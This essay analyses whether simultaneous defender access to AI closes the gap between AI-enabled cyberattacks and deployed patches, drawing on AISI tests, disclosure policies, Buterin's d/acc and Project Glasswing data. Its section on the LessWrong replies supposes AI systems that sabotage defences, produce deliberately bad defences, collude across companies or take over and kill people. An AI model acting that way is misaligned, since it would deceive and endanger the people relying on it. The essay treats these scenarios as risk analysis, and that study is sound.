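# Whether giving defenders the same AI at the same time as attackers closes the lead-time gap

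## What the lead-time gap is

The lead-time gap is the time between the day someone can first do serious harm with a new AI capability and the later day when defences against that harm are in place. AI developers and governments test new models for dangerous skills largely to give everyone else time to prepare, and a common worry is that this time is too short. One proposed solution is to give defenders the same AI as attackers, so that as attackers speed up, software makers also repair flaws faster and vaccine developers design vaccines faster. This resembles defensive accelerationism, Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin's programme for speeding up technologies that favour defence. Giving defenders the same AI could close the gap for some defences but not others, depending on how many days each side needs once it has the AI.

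### Tests as early warning

A dangerous-capability test checks whether a model has knowledge or skills that could do serious harm. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls these tests "harmful capability evaluations" and gives the ability to aid cyberattacks as an example.

For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested each model on 70 short tasks in skills such as cryptography and finding software flaws. The easiest suit a technical person with little security experience, and the hardest usually require a specialist with at least ten years' experience. AISI also uses "cyber ranges", simulated computer networks in which a model has to carry out a whole attack alone. One range, The Last Ones, has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that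 a human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it.

Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, became the first to complete that range in April 2026. By December, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), two newer models had solved Zero Energy, a much harder range, in every completed run. Zero Energy has stronger security controls, and its builders did not plant a way in. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer might not get the same result.

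These tests can overestimate or underestimate a model's cyber skill. The ranges AISI used in July had no human defenders fighting back and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there is weak evidence that a model could break into a well-guarded company. But Bengio and colleagues report that outsiders have drawn more cyber skill out of some models than pre-release tests found, by building better tools around them. Such an underestimate leaves less time to prepare, because the warning comes after the capability is already available.

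Even a perfect test doesn't fix a hospital's software or add to a country's vaccine stocks, so its value depends on what people do between the result and the first misuse. Several studies now estimate that interval for cyberattacks. They compare the best closed models, which users can reach only through the developer, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The comparison matters because a developer can't monitor, restrict or withdraw an open-weight model after release. AISI found that the leading open-weight models performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found that one open-weight model's cyber skills matched those of a closed model 4 months older. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put a later model 6 to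 7 months behind.

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026 and gave it only to selected defenders. In late September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for the company in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu AI was now similarly good at building complete attacks. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and has reasons to stress the danger, but this five-month gap is in line with what the two government testers measured.

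So however accurate the test was, a defence can be ready in time if it takes three months to build, but not if it takes three years. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner calls the interval an "adaptation buffer" and wants governments to use it to build defences. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that controlling who has advanced AI becomes less feasible as more developers can make it, so society should also work on reducing the harm that follows once it spreads. Both proposals depend on how long the defensive work takes.

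### The formula

Three durations are enough to state the problem.

- **Defender time (D)** runs from the day defenders get access to a capability until protection is in place.
- **Attacker time (A)** runs from the day attackers get access until they use the capability to do harm.
- **Head start (H)** is how much earlier defenders get access than attackers.

Put the defenders' access on day 0. Protection is in place on day D. Attackers get access on day H and do harm A days after that, on day H + A. Protection is therefore late by

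**lead-time gap = D − (H + A) = D − A − H**

If defenders need 60 days, attackers need 20 and neither has a head start, the gap is 40 days. During that time, attackers can do harm that no defence yet stops. A head start of at least 40 days for defenders would close the gap.

Simultaneous access, where both sides get the AI on the same date, sets H to zero, which leaves a gap of D − A. That gap is closed only if D is at most A. If the AI halves both times in the example, cutting D to 30 days and A to 10, the gap shrinks from 40 days to 20 but stays open. Any speed-up that cuts D and A by the same proportion shrinks a positive gap but doesn't close it. To close the gap in the example, the AI has to save defenders at least 40 days more than it saves attackers. If attackers come to need almost no time, defenders must also need almost none, or else have a head start.

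Writing D as one number is a simplification. One company installs an update overnight and another installs it the next year, so each has its own D and its own gap. The average can look acceptable even while an attacker is targeting the slowest tenth of companies.

### The stages of defence

Defender time is the total time that four tasks take, if each has to wait for the one before it. Vaccines go through the same sequence.

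| Stage | For a software flaw | For a vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the problem | Locate the mistake in the code | Identify the pathogen and the part of it to target |
| Making a fix | Write corrected code | Design a candidate vaccine |
| Validating the fix | Check that it works and breaks nothing else | Run trials in animals and people, then pass a regulator's review |
| Putting it in place | Install the update on every affected machine | Manufacture doses and vaccinate people |

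Splitting D up this way matters because AI need not speed up every stage. If installation takes 30 days and AI doesn't shorten it, D can't fall below 30 days even if the other stages take no time. There are already signs of this in software. *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic's update on the programme that gave Mythos Preview to about 50 partner organisations, reports that the company and its partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws. According to Anthropic, security work used to be limited by how fast people could find flaws, but by May 2026 it was limited by how fast they could verify, report and patch them, and some maintainers of the affected software had asked the company to slow down.

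### One flaw from discovery to installed fix

Suppose a new AI model becomes available to everyone on day 0. Many programs use the same free code to open image files. That code uses the image size written at the start of each file without checking it. If the size is false, the code writes data where it shouldn't, and an attacker who chooses the data carefully can take over the computer. This mistake is a *vulnerability*, a flaw that an attacker can use. An image made to take over the computer is an *exploit*, a working method of using the flaw.

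On day 3 a researcher finds the mistake with the new model and privately tells the maintainer, the volunteer who looks after the code. The maintainer spends two weeks writing a fix, which is the average time Anthropic gave for serious flaws found by Mythos Preview, and three more days checking that ordinary images still open. On day 20 the maintainer releases the *patch*, the software change that removes the vulnerability. Until then the flaw is a *zero-day*, a vulnerability that someone knows about or uses before a patch exists.

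A hospital views its scans with a program that contains the faulty code. The company that makes the program has to adopt the corrected version, and then the hospital's technicians have to test the update and install it on a quiet night. They finish on day 50, so D is 50.

Attackers have had the same model since day 0. On day 20 they work out the flaw by comparing the maintainer's new code with the old. Two days later they break into the hospital, so A is 22 and the gap is 28 days. If they had found the flaw on their own and attacked on day 8, the gap would have been 42 days.

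The patch therefore helps both attackers and defenders until the hospital installs it. Lee (2026), in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, found that an open-weight model could turn the security fixes in six Firefox releases into working exploits before users had received them, at roughly $1,000 each.

Telling the maintainer first and withholding the details for a while, as the researcher did, is called *coordinated disclosure*. The convention has been to publish the details after 90 days, or about 45 days after a patch if one comes sooner. The deadline puts pressure on the maintainer to fix the flaw, and the wait after a patch gives users time to install it. In the invented case, the details would come out on day 65, 15 days after the hospital became safe. But the attackers did not need those details because they already had the patch.

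That is the main reason the convention is now changing. Project Zero, Google's team of vulnerability researchers, used to allow 90 days for a fix and another 30 for users to install it. Under this *90+30 policy*, a flaw patched on day 47 became public on day 77. Silvanovich (2026) announced in *Policy and Disclosure* in November that the team was dropping the extra 30 days, arguing that attackers can now work out a flaw from its patch almost at once and that the wait creates "a false sense of secrecy". The team will publish each flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a patch exists. This deadline will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. The team is shortening it in steps because software makers warned that a sudden change would expose unfixed flaws to attackers.

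Anthropic made a similar change three days later. Under its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), makers will have 30 days to fix serious flaws reported from January 2027 and 45 days to fix others. Full technical details will follow 30 days after a patch instead of 45. Anthropic reasons that the 90-day window was based on the assumption that two people were unlikely to find the same flaw independently, and that models now make this increasingly likely. The policy allows more time for slower cases, such as critical infrastructure.

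Shorter deadlines push makers to finish their part of D sooner, but users still have to install the fix. With a 30-day limit, the details of the invented flaw would be public on day 33, and the hospital would still be running the faulty code for another 17 days.

The same case shows that A is not a fixed property of attackers. If defenders get the model 30 days early and nothing else changes, the patch still comes out on day 20. Attackers get the model on day 30 and, if they could not use the patch without it, need only two days to strike, so A falls from 22 days to 2. The gap is now 50 − 2 − 30, or 18 days. The 30-day head start cuts the gap by only 10 days because attackers had spent 20 of their original 22 days waiting for a patch to study.

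### Access, use and protection

"Defenders have the same AI" can mean that they can get it, that they use it, or that it has made them safe. The formula is about the third, but simultaneous access guarantees only the first. The invented hospital could have subscribed to the model on day 0 but never did. It became protected on day 50 through the work of a researcher and a maintainer it had never heard of. A defender can also use the AI intensively and stay exposed, if the AI produces only a long list of flaws that nobody has time to fix.

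Attackers and defenders who have access to the same AI won't necessarily both use it, because they face different obstacles. Bengio and colleagues point out that there is no standard way to assure the quality of AI security tools, which makes them hard to adopt in critical sectors where reliability is essential. Attackers don't need that assurance because they can tolerate a tool that fails one time in five, a failure rate that may be unacceptable in a power station.

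Anthropic's (2026) public counts of flaws its models have found in open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, show the gap between using a model and being protected. By 2 November 2026 the company had reported 5,087 flaws to maintainers and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight. The share of real flaws that have been fixed is probably higher, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it, and more than half of the reports went out without an outside check, so some may be false alarms. But the 629 are patches that maintainers have released, and Anthropic notes that release doesn't guarantee wide installation. In the invented case, the flaw would have been counted as patched on day 20, 30 days before the hospital was safe.

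## The argument that shared access protects defenders

The fullest case for shared access comes from three essays that Buterin wrote between 2023 and 2025. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), he found that one generation of technology often causes a problem that the next one fixes. Cities that industry had filled with smog now have much cleaner air, and the ozone layer is recovering. But he stressed that neither repair was automatic. The ozone layer is recovering because governments acted together through the Montreal Protocol.

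Buterin applied the idea to advanced AI in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). *AI 2027* is a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025. In its darker ending, an AI far more capable than any human wins the trust of governments and then, in 2030, kills almost everyone with a dozen biological weapons. Buterin objected that the leading AI gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly the same, even though cancer is cured by 2029 in the same scenario. He asked what would happen if both sides got "AI superpowers".

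The attacker in that exchange is an AI with its own aims, whereas most of the evidence on cyberattacks concerns people who misuse AI. The reasoning about time is much the same in both cases. Buterin doesn't lay it out in numbered steps, but it needs four claims:

1. Effective defences against the attacks are possible.
2. AI that makes attackers more capable also makes defenders more capable, if theirs is about as good.
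3. Defenders can have those defences working by the time attackers are ready.
4. No attacker gets so far ahead that it can stop defenders from acting.

Buterin admits that he is more optimistic than most security experts about whether defences are possible. He thinks that air filters, ultraviolet lamps and rapid tests could together cut the spread of airborne diseases by a factor of ten to twenty, and that software security will eventually favour defenders. He also argues that a defence doesn't have to stop every attack, because a high chance that an attack would even partly fail might deter an AI that already has a strong position to lose.

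His example of AI helping both sides is a superintelligent bug finder. If only attackers have it, they will find many flaws. If everyone has it, software developers can run it on their code and remove the flaws before release, so attackers never reach them. In the formula, this reduces D to zero for new software, but it doesn't help with the flawed code that hospitals and power companies have already installed.

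To support the claim about timing, Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters by then. This is a fair reply to *AI 2027*, which assumes such factories. The argument is much weaker for the present, when a hospital's technicians have to install an update by hand. Buterin agrees that many of his countermeasures would be unrealistic to deploy quickly in today's world.

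The last claim, that no attacker gets too far ahead, is the one he has worried about most. In 2023 he called a balance of power among many AIs "an inherently unstable equilibrium". He drew on his experience with Ethereum, where it took deliberate effort to cut one program's share of the network from above 70% to under 45%. An AI that improves itself might pull ahead quickly, and nothing would then restore the balance. By 2025 he saw this worry as a reason to spread AI more widely, since he thinks defence is unrealistic in worlds where one actor is far ahead. He still listed conditions. The leading AI must not control everyone's police and physical security, be able to hack all defences at once, or dominate public information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

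### Why d/acc asks for more than equal access

Buterin denies that this argument means governments should simply let everyone have the best AI. He expands "d/acc" as "decentralized and democratic differential defensive acceleration" in *d/acc: one year later* (2025). "Differential" means speeding up some technologies more than others, and he wants to favour those that help people protect themselves more than they help people attack.

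He criticises supporters of decentralised AI who pay too little attention to defence. If attacking stays easier than defending, he argues, spreading the technology leaves a constant risk of catastrophe, or of a strongman who offers protection and then never gives up power. Equal access leaves D and A to be determined by the technology, while d/acc tries to reduce D more than A.

It is hard to help defenders without also helping attackers, because many tools serve both. A bug finder, for example, is useful to either side, while an air filter is a much safer project because it is hard to use in an attack. Bengio and colleagues warn that building AI for defence may also speed up offence, and they treat it as an open question whether a given defensive project will make people safer overall.

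Buterin also concedes a good deal on speed. He was most persuaded by an objection to his 2023 essay from people working on AI safety. They said that half a century would be enough time to build good defences, but that AI matching human abilities might be three years away and superintelligence another three, so someone would also have to slow the dangerous work down. In response, he proposed in 2025 starting with legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI hacks and uses to cause a catastrophe, which would give them a reason to secure it.

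If liability proved too weak, Vitalik Buterin would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years at a critical moment. One version would put a chip in industrial AI hardware that lets it run only if three international bodies approve every week. He calls both liability and the computing limit temporary measures, because what needs a supercomputer today will probably run on a laptop in five years. In his reply to *AI 2027*, he repeated that slowing superintelligent AI is good, and that making a frontier model open source doesn't by itself make it good to build one faster.

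A pause of this kind delays the AI for both sides, so H stays at zero. It lets defenders do slow work, such as fitting filters or replacing old computers, before day 0. Buterin's programme therefore depends on defenders having extra time as well as equal tools.

### The case for wide access

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reach a similar policy from different assumptions. They expect AI to spread through society slowly, as earlier general-purpose technologies did, and they doubt the catastrophic scenarios that Buterin takes seriously. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that giving defenders powerful AI often shifts the advantage to them, because they can search their own systems and fix flaws before attackers find them.

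They add that a model usually can't distinguish attack from defence. A marketing department and a criminal stealing passwords might send the same request for a persuasive email. If developers respond by making models useless for finding bugs, defenders lose the tool while determined attackers train their own. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather put the protection in email filters, browsers and operating systems, where attacks reach their targets.

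The argument's best historical evidence is the *fuzzer*, a program that feeds software huge numbers of malformed inputs to see what makes it crash. For years, fuzzers have found flaws on a scale no person could match, and anyone could download one. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) points out that fuzzers nonetheless became mainly defensive tools. The defensive side of the industry paid for much of their development, and defenders had fuller access to the systems they were testing.

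The precedent is real, but it mostly concerns finding flaws, and a fuzzer doesn't install the fixes. Kapoor and Narayanan concede that attackers don't have to go through the slow process by which an organisation adopts a new technology, and they expect schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies to be at real risk. This is in tension with their optimism, because the slow adoption that makes them doubt sudden mass unemployment also slows down defenders but, by their own account, not attackers.

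Narayanan and Kapoor still prefer wide access because they think restrictions would achieve little. Open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones, so restrictions might delay attackers by a few months, and they want governments to spend heavily on defence with or without that delay. In *You Can't Export Control the Future*, the International Center for Law & Economics makes the same case to American policymakers, arguing that as open-weight models spread, hardening the systems people use matters more than denying adversaries computing power. Narayanan and Kapoor warn, however, that open releases would help if AI turns out to be a normal technology but might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course.

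Some experimental evidence suggests that defenders can roughly match attackers when both have similar AI. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper on the European Union's product-security law, cites 23 contests between attacking and defending AI agents. The defenders patched 54% of the flaws, while the attackers gained initial access in 28% of cases. When the defenders also had to keep their services running and block every intrusion, the difference was no longer statistically significant. But a defending agent in such a contest works directly on the machine it protects, so it doesn't have to wait for a software company to adopt the fix or for a hospital to find a quiet night to install it.

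### The replies on LessWrong

Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote the scenario, reposted Buterin's essay on LessWrong as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* and replied to it point by point. He agreed that blanket hostility to open source is becoming riskier and that defence has better prospects if advanced AI takes longer to arrive. He also agreed that a rival company with a trustworthy AI could prepare countermeasures to any particular attack, including one with bioweapons, quickly enough.

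He doubts that rival would exist, because he expects the leading companies to merge, or to drive the others out of business, before the dangerous moment. He also thinks a six-month lead would probably be decisive, because AI would be improving so fast by then that the leader could invent an attack its rivals hadn't thought of, or sabotage their defences. He would be more hopeful if several companies stayed within three months of the leader. But at least one of them would need an AI that really was on people's side, and he guesses that making one would delay that company by more than three months.

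Another commenter, abramdemski, argued that because all the best AIs in *AI 2027* belong to one coalition, they could fail to produce a defence that threatened their plans, or produce a bad one. Access does little to protect defenders if their AI is working for the attacker. Having several AI companies might not solve this. The researcher Lukas Finnveden argued that AIs from different companies could all turn out hostile and agree to share the gains.

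Tom Davidson, another researcher, thought Kokotajlo overstated the importance of a six-month lead. Building physical infrastructure takes years, and he argued that this applies to an AI trying to take over as well as to the people trying to stop it. If the attack requires years of construction, a defender who starts six months late still has time.

In the formula, if the attacker gets the AI six months before the defenders do, H is minus six months, which adds six months to the gap. The gap can still be zero, but only if A is at least six months longer than D. If a takeover takes 36 months of building and the defence takes 30, the defenders finish just in time. If both take 36 months, or any other equal length of time, the defenders finish six months late. Davidson's reply therefore works only if attackers have more slow physical work than defenders. That may be true of a robot army, but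 a computer break-in requires no construction.

In a comment under Kokotajlo's post, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superhuman AI since the 2000s, doubted that people would build the defences even if they could. He hadn't yet read Buterin's essay and was answering the general hope that defensive AI will stay ahead. He asked why nobody had built an AI beforehand that could talk people out of the delusions that chatbots had encouraged, and added that even Covid-19 had not led to massive investment in fast defences.

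This objection differs from Kokotajlo's and applies just as well to ordinary cyberattacks. If a hospital ignores a new model for 200 days, those days count towards its D, no matter how much time the model would have saved.

The record since then is more mixed than Yudkowsky's examples suggest. Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing began searching their own code months before comparable open-weight models appeared. They also seem to have kept up with other security work. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) found that software makers in the programme did not become slower at fixing flaws that outsiders reported, although the result excludes flaws that nobody has yet fixed and disclosed. But these partners are some of the best-resourced defenders in the world, and Anthropic had given them the tool and asked them to use it.

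### The argument in numbers

The timing claim is the easiest to test, at least in theory. Suppose that without AI, defenders need 120 days to protect against a software flaw and attackers need 40 days to exploit it. Both sides then get the same model on the same day. For defenders, the model makes finding flaws ten times as fast and writing fixes three times as fast, but doesn't speed up validation or installation. It also makes attackers ten times as fast.

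| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | 30 days | 3 days |
| Making a fix | 15 days | 5 days |
| Validating the fix | 15 days | 15 days |
| Installing it | 60 days | 60 days |
| **Defender time (D)** | **120 days** | **83 days** |
| **Attacker time (A)** | **40 days** | **4 days** |
| **Lead-time gap (D − A)** | **80 days** | **79 days** |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend much on them. AI saves the defenders 37 days and the attackers 36, so the gap shrinks by only one day. With the same model, defenders become about 1.4 times as fast overall, while attackers become ten times as fast.

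The difference comes from the work that AI doesn't speed up. Validation and installation still take 75 days together, so replacing the model in the table with a perfect one would save defenders only 8 more days. Halving the installation time would save 30 days and reduce the gap to 49. In this example, by contrast, AI can shorten every stage of the attackers' work.

When many flaws arrive at once instead of one, D also depends on how many the defenders can handle each week. *Constraint Migration* (2026) treats defence as a line of stages, each with its own capacity, and proves that the line speeds up only if AI improves every stage that was originally a bottleneck. If a hospital's technicians can install three updates a week, they will install three whether its suppliers send four or forty. The rest wait, which makes D longer for each.

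Yun, Etcibasi and colleagues (2026), in *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces*, modelled unpatched flaws as a queue. Flaws join the queue when they appear and leave when someone patches or exploits them. In one example, 5 flaws arrive in each unit of time, defenders can patch 2.5, and attackers exploit 2.06. If AI makes everything four times as fast, including the arrival of flaws, the number of open flaws stays the same but attackers exploit 8.24 in each unit of time. If everything else speeds up but defenders don't use AI, attackers exploit 13.23. In this example, defenders are better off with the AI than without it, but they suffer four times as many successful attacks as before anyone had it.

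That result relies heavily on the assumption that AI also quadruples the supply of flaws. If the arrival rate stayed at 5 while defenders' capacity rose from 2.5 to 10, defenders could clear the queue, even against faster attackers. This is close to the future Buterin expects, in which developers remove most flaws before release. Whether shared access works therefore depends in large part on whether AI mainly uncovers a limited stock of old flaws or helps people write new ones faster.

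The slowest stage of defense can also change as AI improves, so it is not always installation that limits how fast defenders can respond. In a numerical example from *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), AI speeds up patching until discovery becomes the slower of the two defensive processes. Attackers then multiply faster than defenders can find the flaws, and the number of exploits grows without limit.

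For the argument to succeed in the four-stage example, at least one assumption has to change. Defenders could automate the slow stages, but even cutting validation and installation to one day each would leave D at 10 days, against an attacker time of 4. A 79-day head start for defenders would close the gap, and Toner wants governments to use this kind of interval. The defenders' 83 days would also be enough if attackers had a slow stage of their own, such as 90 days of laboratory work that AI couldn't shorten.

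The remaining possibility is to have the defence working before the dangerous capability exists, so that most of D is over by day 0. Software that shipped without the flaw needs no patch, and a building with good air filters doesn't have to wait for someone to identify the virus. Buterin describes this as choosing to "armor the sheep" instead of hunting down all the wolves. Kokotajlo replied that this isn't always feasible, giving the example of murder, which societies deal with by catching murderers because they can't put everyone in body armour.

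## Finding flaws and writing fixes with AI

In the four-stage example, AI cut the time to find a flaw from 30 days to 3 and the time to write a fix from 15 days to 5. Results from 2026 support the first reduction better than the second. Several members of Project Glasswing told Anthropic that they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast with Mythos Preview. AI also speeds up writing fixes, but people still have to check both the flaw and the fix, and volunteer-run projects have too few people to keep up.

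### From a suspected flaw to a released patch

A model that searches a program for flaws produces a list of suspected ones. Before a patch can be released, someone has to reproduce the flaw, judge its severity, rule out duplicates, report it, design a fix and test the fix for side effects.

AI is now good at reproducing flaws, which means building an input that makes the program misbehave, such as an image file with a false size. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers*, quotes Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation, which works on widely used encryption software. He says that an engineer can verify a report right away if it comes with a working exploit. He also says that AI reports were "appalling" 18 months earlier, but that Anthropic's are sometimes better than those from people.

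Models are worse at judging severity. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, looked at flaws rated by both the maintainers and Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, the two most serious ratings, while the maintainers did so for only 51.3%. Severity depends on things the code doesn't always show, such as whether an outsider's data can ever reach the faulty line. A model often has to guess at these things, which maintainers usually know.

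Duplicate reports are a growing problem because many people now run similar models on the same code. The security-data company VulnCheck noted in June that the firm AISLE had found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it. Someone who finds a flaw can search public records for an earlier report, but only the maintainer can see the reports sent privately.

AI also writes the reports on flaws. In *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the file-transfer tool curl, complains that AI reports are too long even when the flaw is simple. He thinks people still write much better ones.

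A model can then draft the fix, and Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that many of the project's partners use Mythos Preview for this. But someone has to check that the draft removes the flaw and doesn't, for example, make the program reject valid images. Automatic tests only catch problems in behaviour that somebody thought to test. The people in charge of the software still decide whether to release the patch, and they will get the complaints if it breaks something.

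### What Project Glasswing found and what maintainers fixed

Project Glasswing's partners search their own software, while Anthropic searches open-source software. Outsiders can check only the open-source results. The German AI news site KIberblick points out in *Glasswing* (2026) that flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and quietly patch in their own products don't appear in Anthropic's public records.

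By 22 May 2026, Anthropic's models had flagged 23,019 candidate flaws in more than 1,000 open-source projects, and Mythos Preview had rated 6,202 of them high or critical. Security specialists, nearly all from six outside firms, had checked 1,752 of those 6,202. They found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% deserved the high or critical rating. Anthropic had reported 530 high or critical flaws to maintainers, who had patched 75. It had not yet managed to report another 827 confirmed serious flaws.

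Anthropic said there were so few patches because it was early in the 90-day disclosure period, some fixes went unannounced, and many maintainers had more work than they could handle. Later counts, which cover flaws of every severity, suggest that the 90-day period was only a small part of the explanation.

| | 22 May | Early September | 2 November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 26,153 | 37,966 |
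| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | about 2,300 | 5,087 |
| Patched, according to Anthropic's dashboard | 97 | 421 | 629 |
| Marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger | – | 202 | 217 |

By early September, the 90-day deadline had passed for all 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May. Even if all 421 patches on the dashboard were for those reports, maintainers would have fixed only about a quarter of the reported flaws. Some of the rest were probably false alarms, because Anthropic had sent 1,129 of the reports unchecked, at the maintainers' request. But many real flaws must have stayed open past the deadline.

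Anthropic then reported flaws much faster than maintainers fixed them. The number of known patches rose by 208 between early September and 2 November, or roughly 100 a month. That left 4,458 reported flaws without a known patch. At 100 a month, maintainers would need more than three years to clear them, even if Anthropic never reported another. This is a rough upper estimate, because the 4,458 include false alarms, flaws fixed without an announcement and flaws that maintainers have decided not to fix.

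Anthropic's average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw is a poor guide to how long a typical report waits. When Anthropic published that average in May, maintainers had patched only about one in seven of the serious flaws it had reported. If the average covers only the patched flaws, it leaves out all the slow cases.

Anthropic also has a backlog. By November, outside firms had reviewed 6,376 candidates, about a sixth of the total, and confirmed 6,009 as real. Only 1,862 findings had gone to maintainers through this process. Some of the others were duplicates, but Anthropic says many confirmed flaws remained unreported because it and the firms lacked the capacity to report them. The company described itself as "bottlenecked on our human capacity" in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

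That post introduced OSS Scanner, a free service that sends the model's reports straight to projects that sign up, with no human review. Maintainers check the reports themselves, which removes Anthropic's queue. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* (2026) acknowledges that many projects are already overwhelmed, and says the service is for those that can keep up with verified high and critical reports. Unreviewed reports have no 90-day deadline, so maintainers can at least leave them for later.

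### VulnCheck's objections

Garrity has followed Project Glasswing since April to see whether its results match Anthropic's claims. His employer sells vulnerability data and promotes its products in his posts, but his figures come from Anthropic's records.

One of those records is the *ledger*, a public list with an entry for each flaw that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. At first an entry shows little more than a date and a *hash*, a string of characters calculated from the flaw's details. Nobody can work out the flaw from the hash. When Anthropic later publishes the details, anyone can recalculate the hash and confirm that the company hasn't changed them.

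In September, the ledger listed 202 flaws as fixed, while the dashboard listed 421. Garrity also found 82 CVEs, the standard public identifiers for known flaws, in the main ledger but only 70 in a separate CVE list. He suspected that AI had helped compile the records and that nobody had reviewed them properly.

By November the gap between the two counts had grown. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) cited the ledger's 217 fixes and called the result "a staggering failure". Poireault (2026) repeated the figure in a news report, *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Anthropic did not respond to a request for comment for that report.

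KIberblick compared the ledger with the dashboard and found that VulnCheck had copied the numbers correctly but chosen the less favourable one. The dashboard counts a fix whether or not the maintainer replied to Anthropic. The choice greatly affects the trend, because the ledger had gained 15 fixes since September and the dashboard 208. VulnCheck had itself traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic, which also suggests that 217 is too low, although a flaw can have a CVE before it has a patch.

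VulnCheck also objected that the ledger's duplicates had jumped from 2 to more than 1,600 in two months. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a ledger duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, so the jump reflects Anthropic's models repeatedly finding the same flaws. Garrity had instead taken it as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws while Anthropic withheld them. Anthropic often noticed the duplicates only after reporting them, and had to lower three of its published totals in November as a result.

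Garrity has better evidence of delay. In September he found 18 flaws listed in the ledger that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. The AI saved no time in those cases, however early it had found the flaws.

He also doubts Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings are real. That rate covers only the findings that outside firms have reviewed, and it includes duplicates and flaws that the maintainer is unlikely to fix, for instance because no attacker could normally reach the faulty code. It is a reasonable measure of whether the model has found a real mistake, but it doesn't show how many of the reports help a maintainer. The curl project has published unusually detailed figures on how many do.

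### What happened at curl

Stenberg estimates that curl's code runs in thirty billion installations, on devices from phones to cars. In May, he announced in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026) that a Mythos Preview scan had found one vulnerability. The scan had listed five vulnerabilities as confirmed, but according to Garrity, three were false alarms, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability of low severity.

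Curl did have other flaws. A later release fixed 18 more, a record for the project, including one that was 25 years old. The release followed what SecurityWeek's *25-Year-Old Vulnerability Patched in Curl* describes as a community effort to find flaws. A clean result from one scan is therefore weak evidence that a program is safe.

The project signed up for OSS Scanner in October and received 45 vulnerability reports in a single email on 5 November. After checking them all, the maintainers classed five as low-severity vulnerabilities, 36 as ordinary bugs and three as not bugs. The remaining report had the problem backwards, and its suggested change would have created the vulnerability it warned about. VulnCheck reported 19 rejected out of 34 in a post written when the maintainers had assessed only some of the reports.

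About nine in ten reports pointed to something worth fixing, but only one in nine was a vulnerability. Anthropic's own trial of the scanner had gone much better. Pogorelec reports that professional testers checked 97 findings from 48 projects and judged 85 fit to report, with 11 duplicates and one false alarm. The scanner had rated all 97 as high or critical, whereas it had rated 44 of the 45 curl findings as low. The curl maintainers had also recently raised their standard for calling something a vulnerability.

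The curl project dealt with most of the bugs within weeks, and 11 were still open when Stenberg wrote about the results. But he describes curl's key maintainers as strained and overloaded, even though the project has an experienced team and a lead developer who works on it full time. He says nonsense reports from AI have practically disappeared since spring 2026. A large number of accurate reports is harder to deal with, because the maintainers can't dismiss them after a quick look.

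Fixing flaws also brings in more reports. Each time curl announces a set of vulnerabilities and fixes, people use AI to look for similar mistakes elsewhere in the code and for anything the fixes missed. This makes the code safer, but it adds reports to the queue just after the maintainers have shortened it.

Since 26 October, curl has asked people to report low- and medium-severity vulnerabilities in public and has kept only high and critical ones private. Stenberg hopes more people will help check and fix flaws. Attackers can now read about a minor flaw before the fix is available, which he calls unfortunate but unavoidable. In the formula's terms, curl is trying to shorten D for all its flaws and accepts a shorter A for the minor ones.

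### Organisations that fix their own code

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed AI-found flaws much faster than most of the projects Anthropic sent reports to. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) report in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in two weeks, 14 of them high-severity. Mozilla fixed all 22 in Firefox 148. It then searched with an early version of Mythos Preview and fixed 271 more in Firefox 150, released in April.

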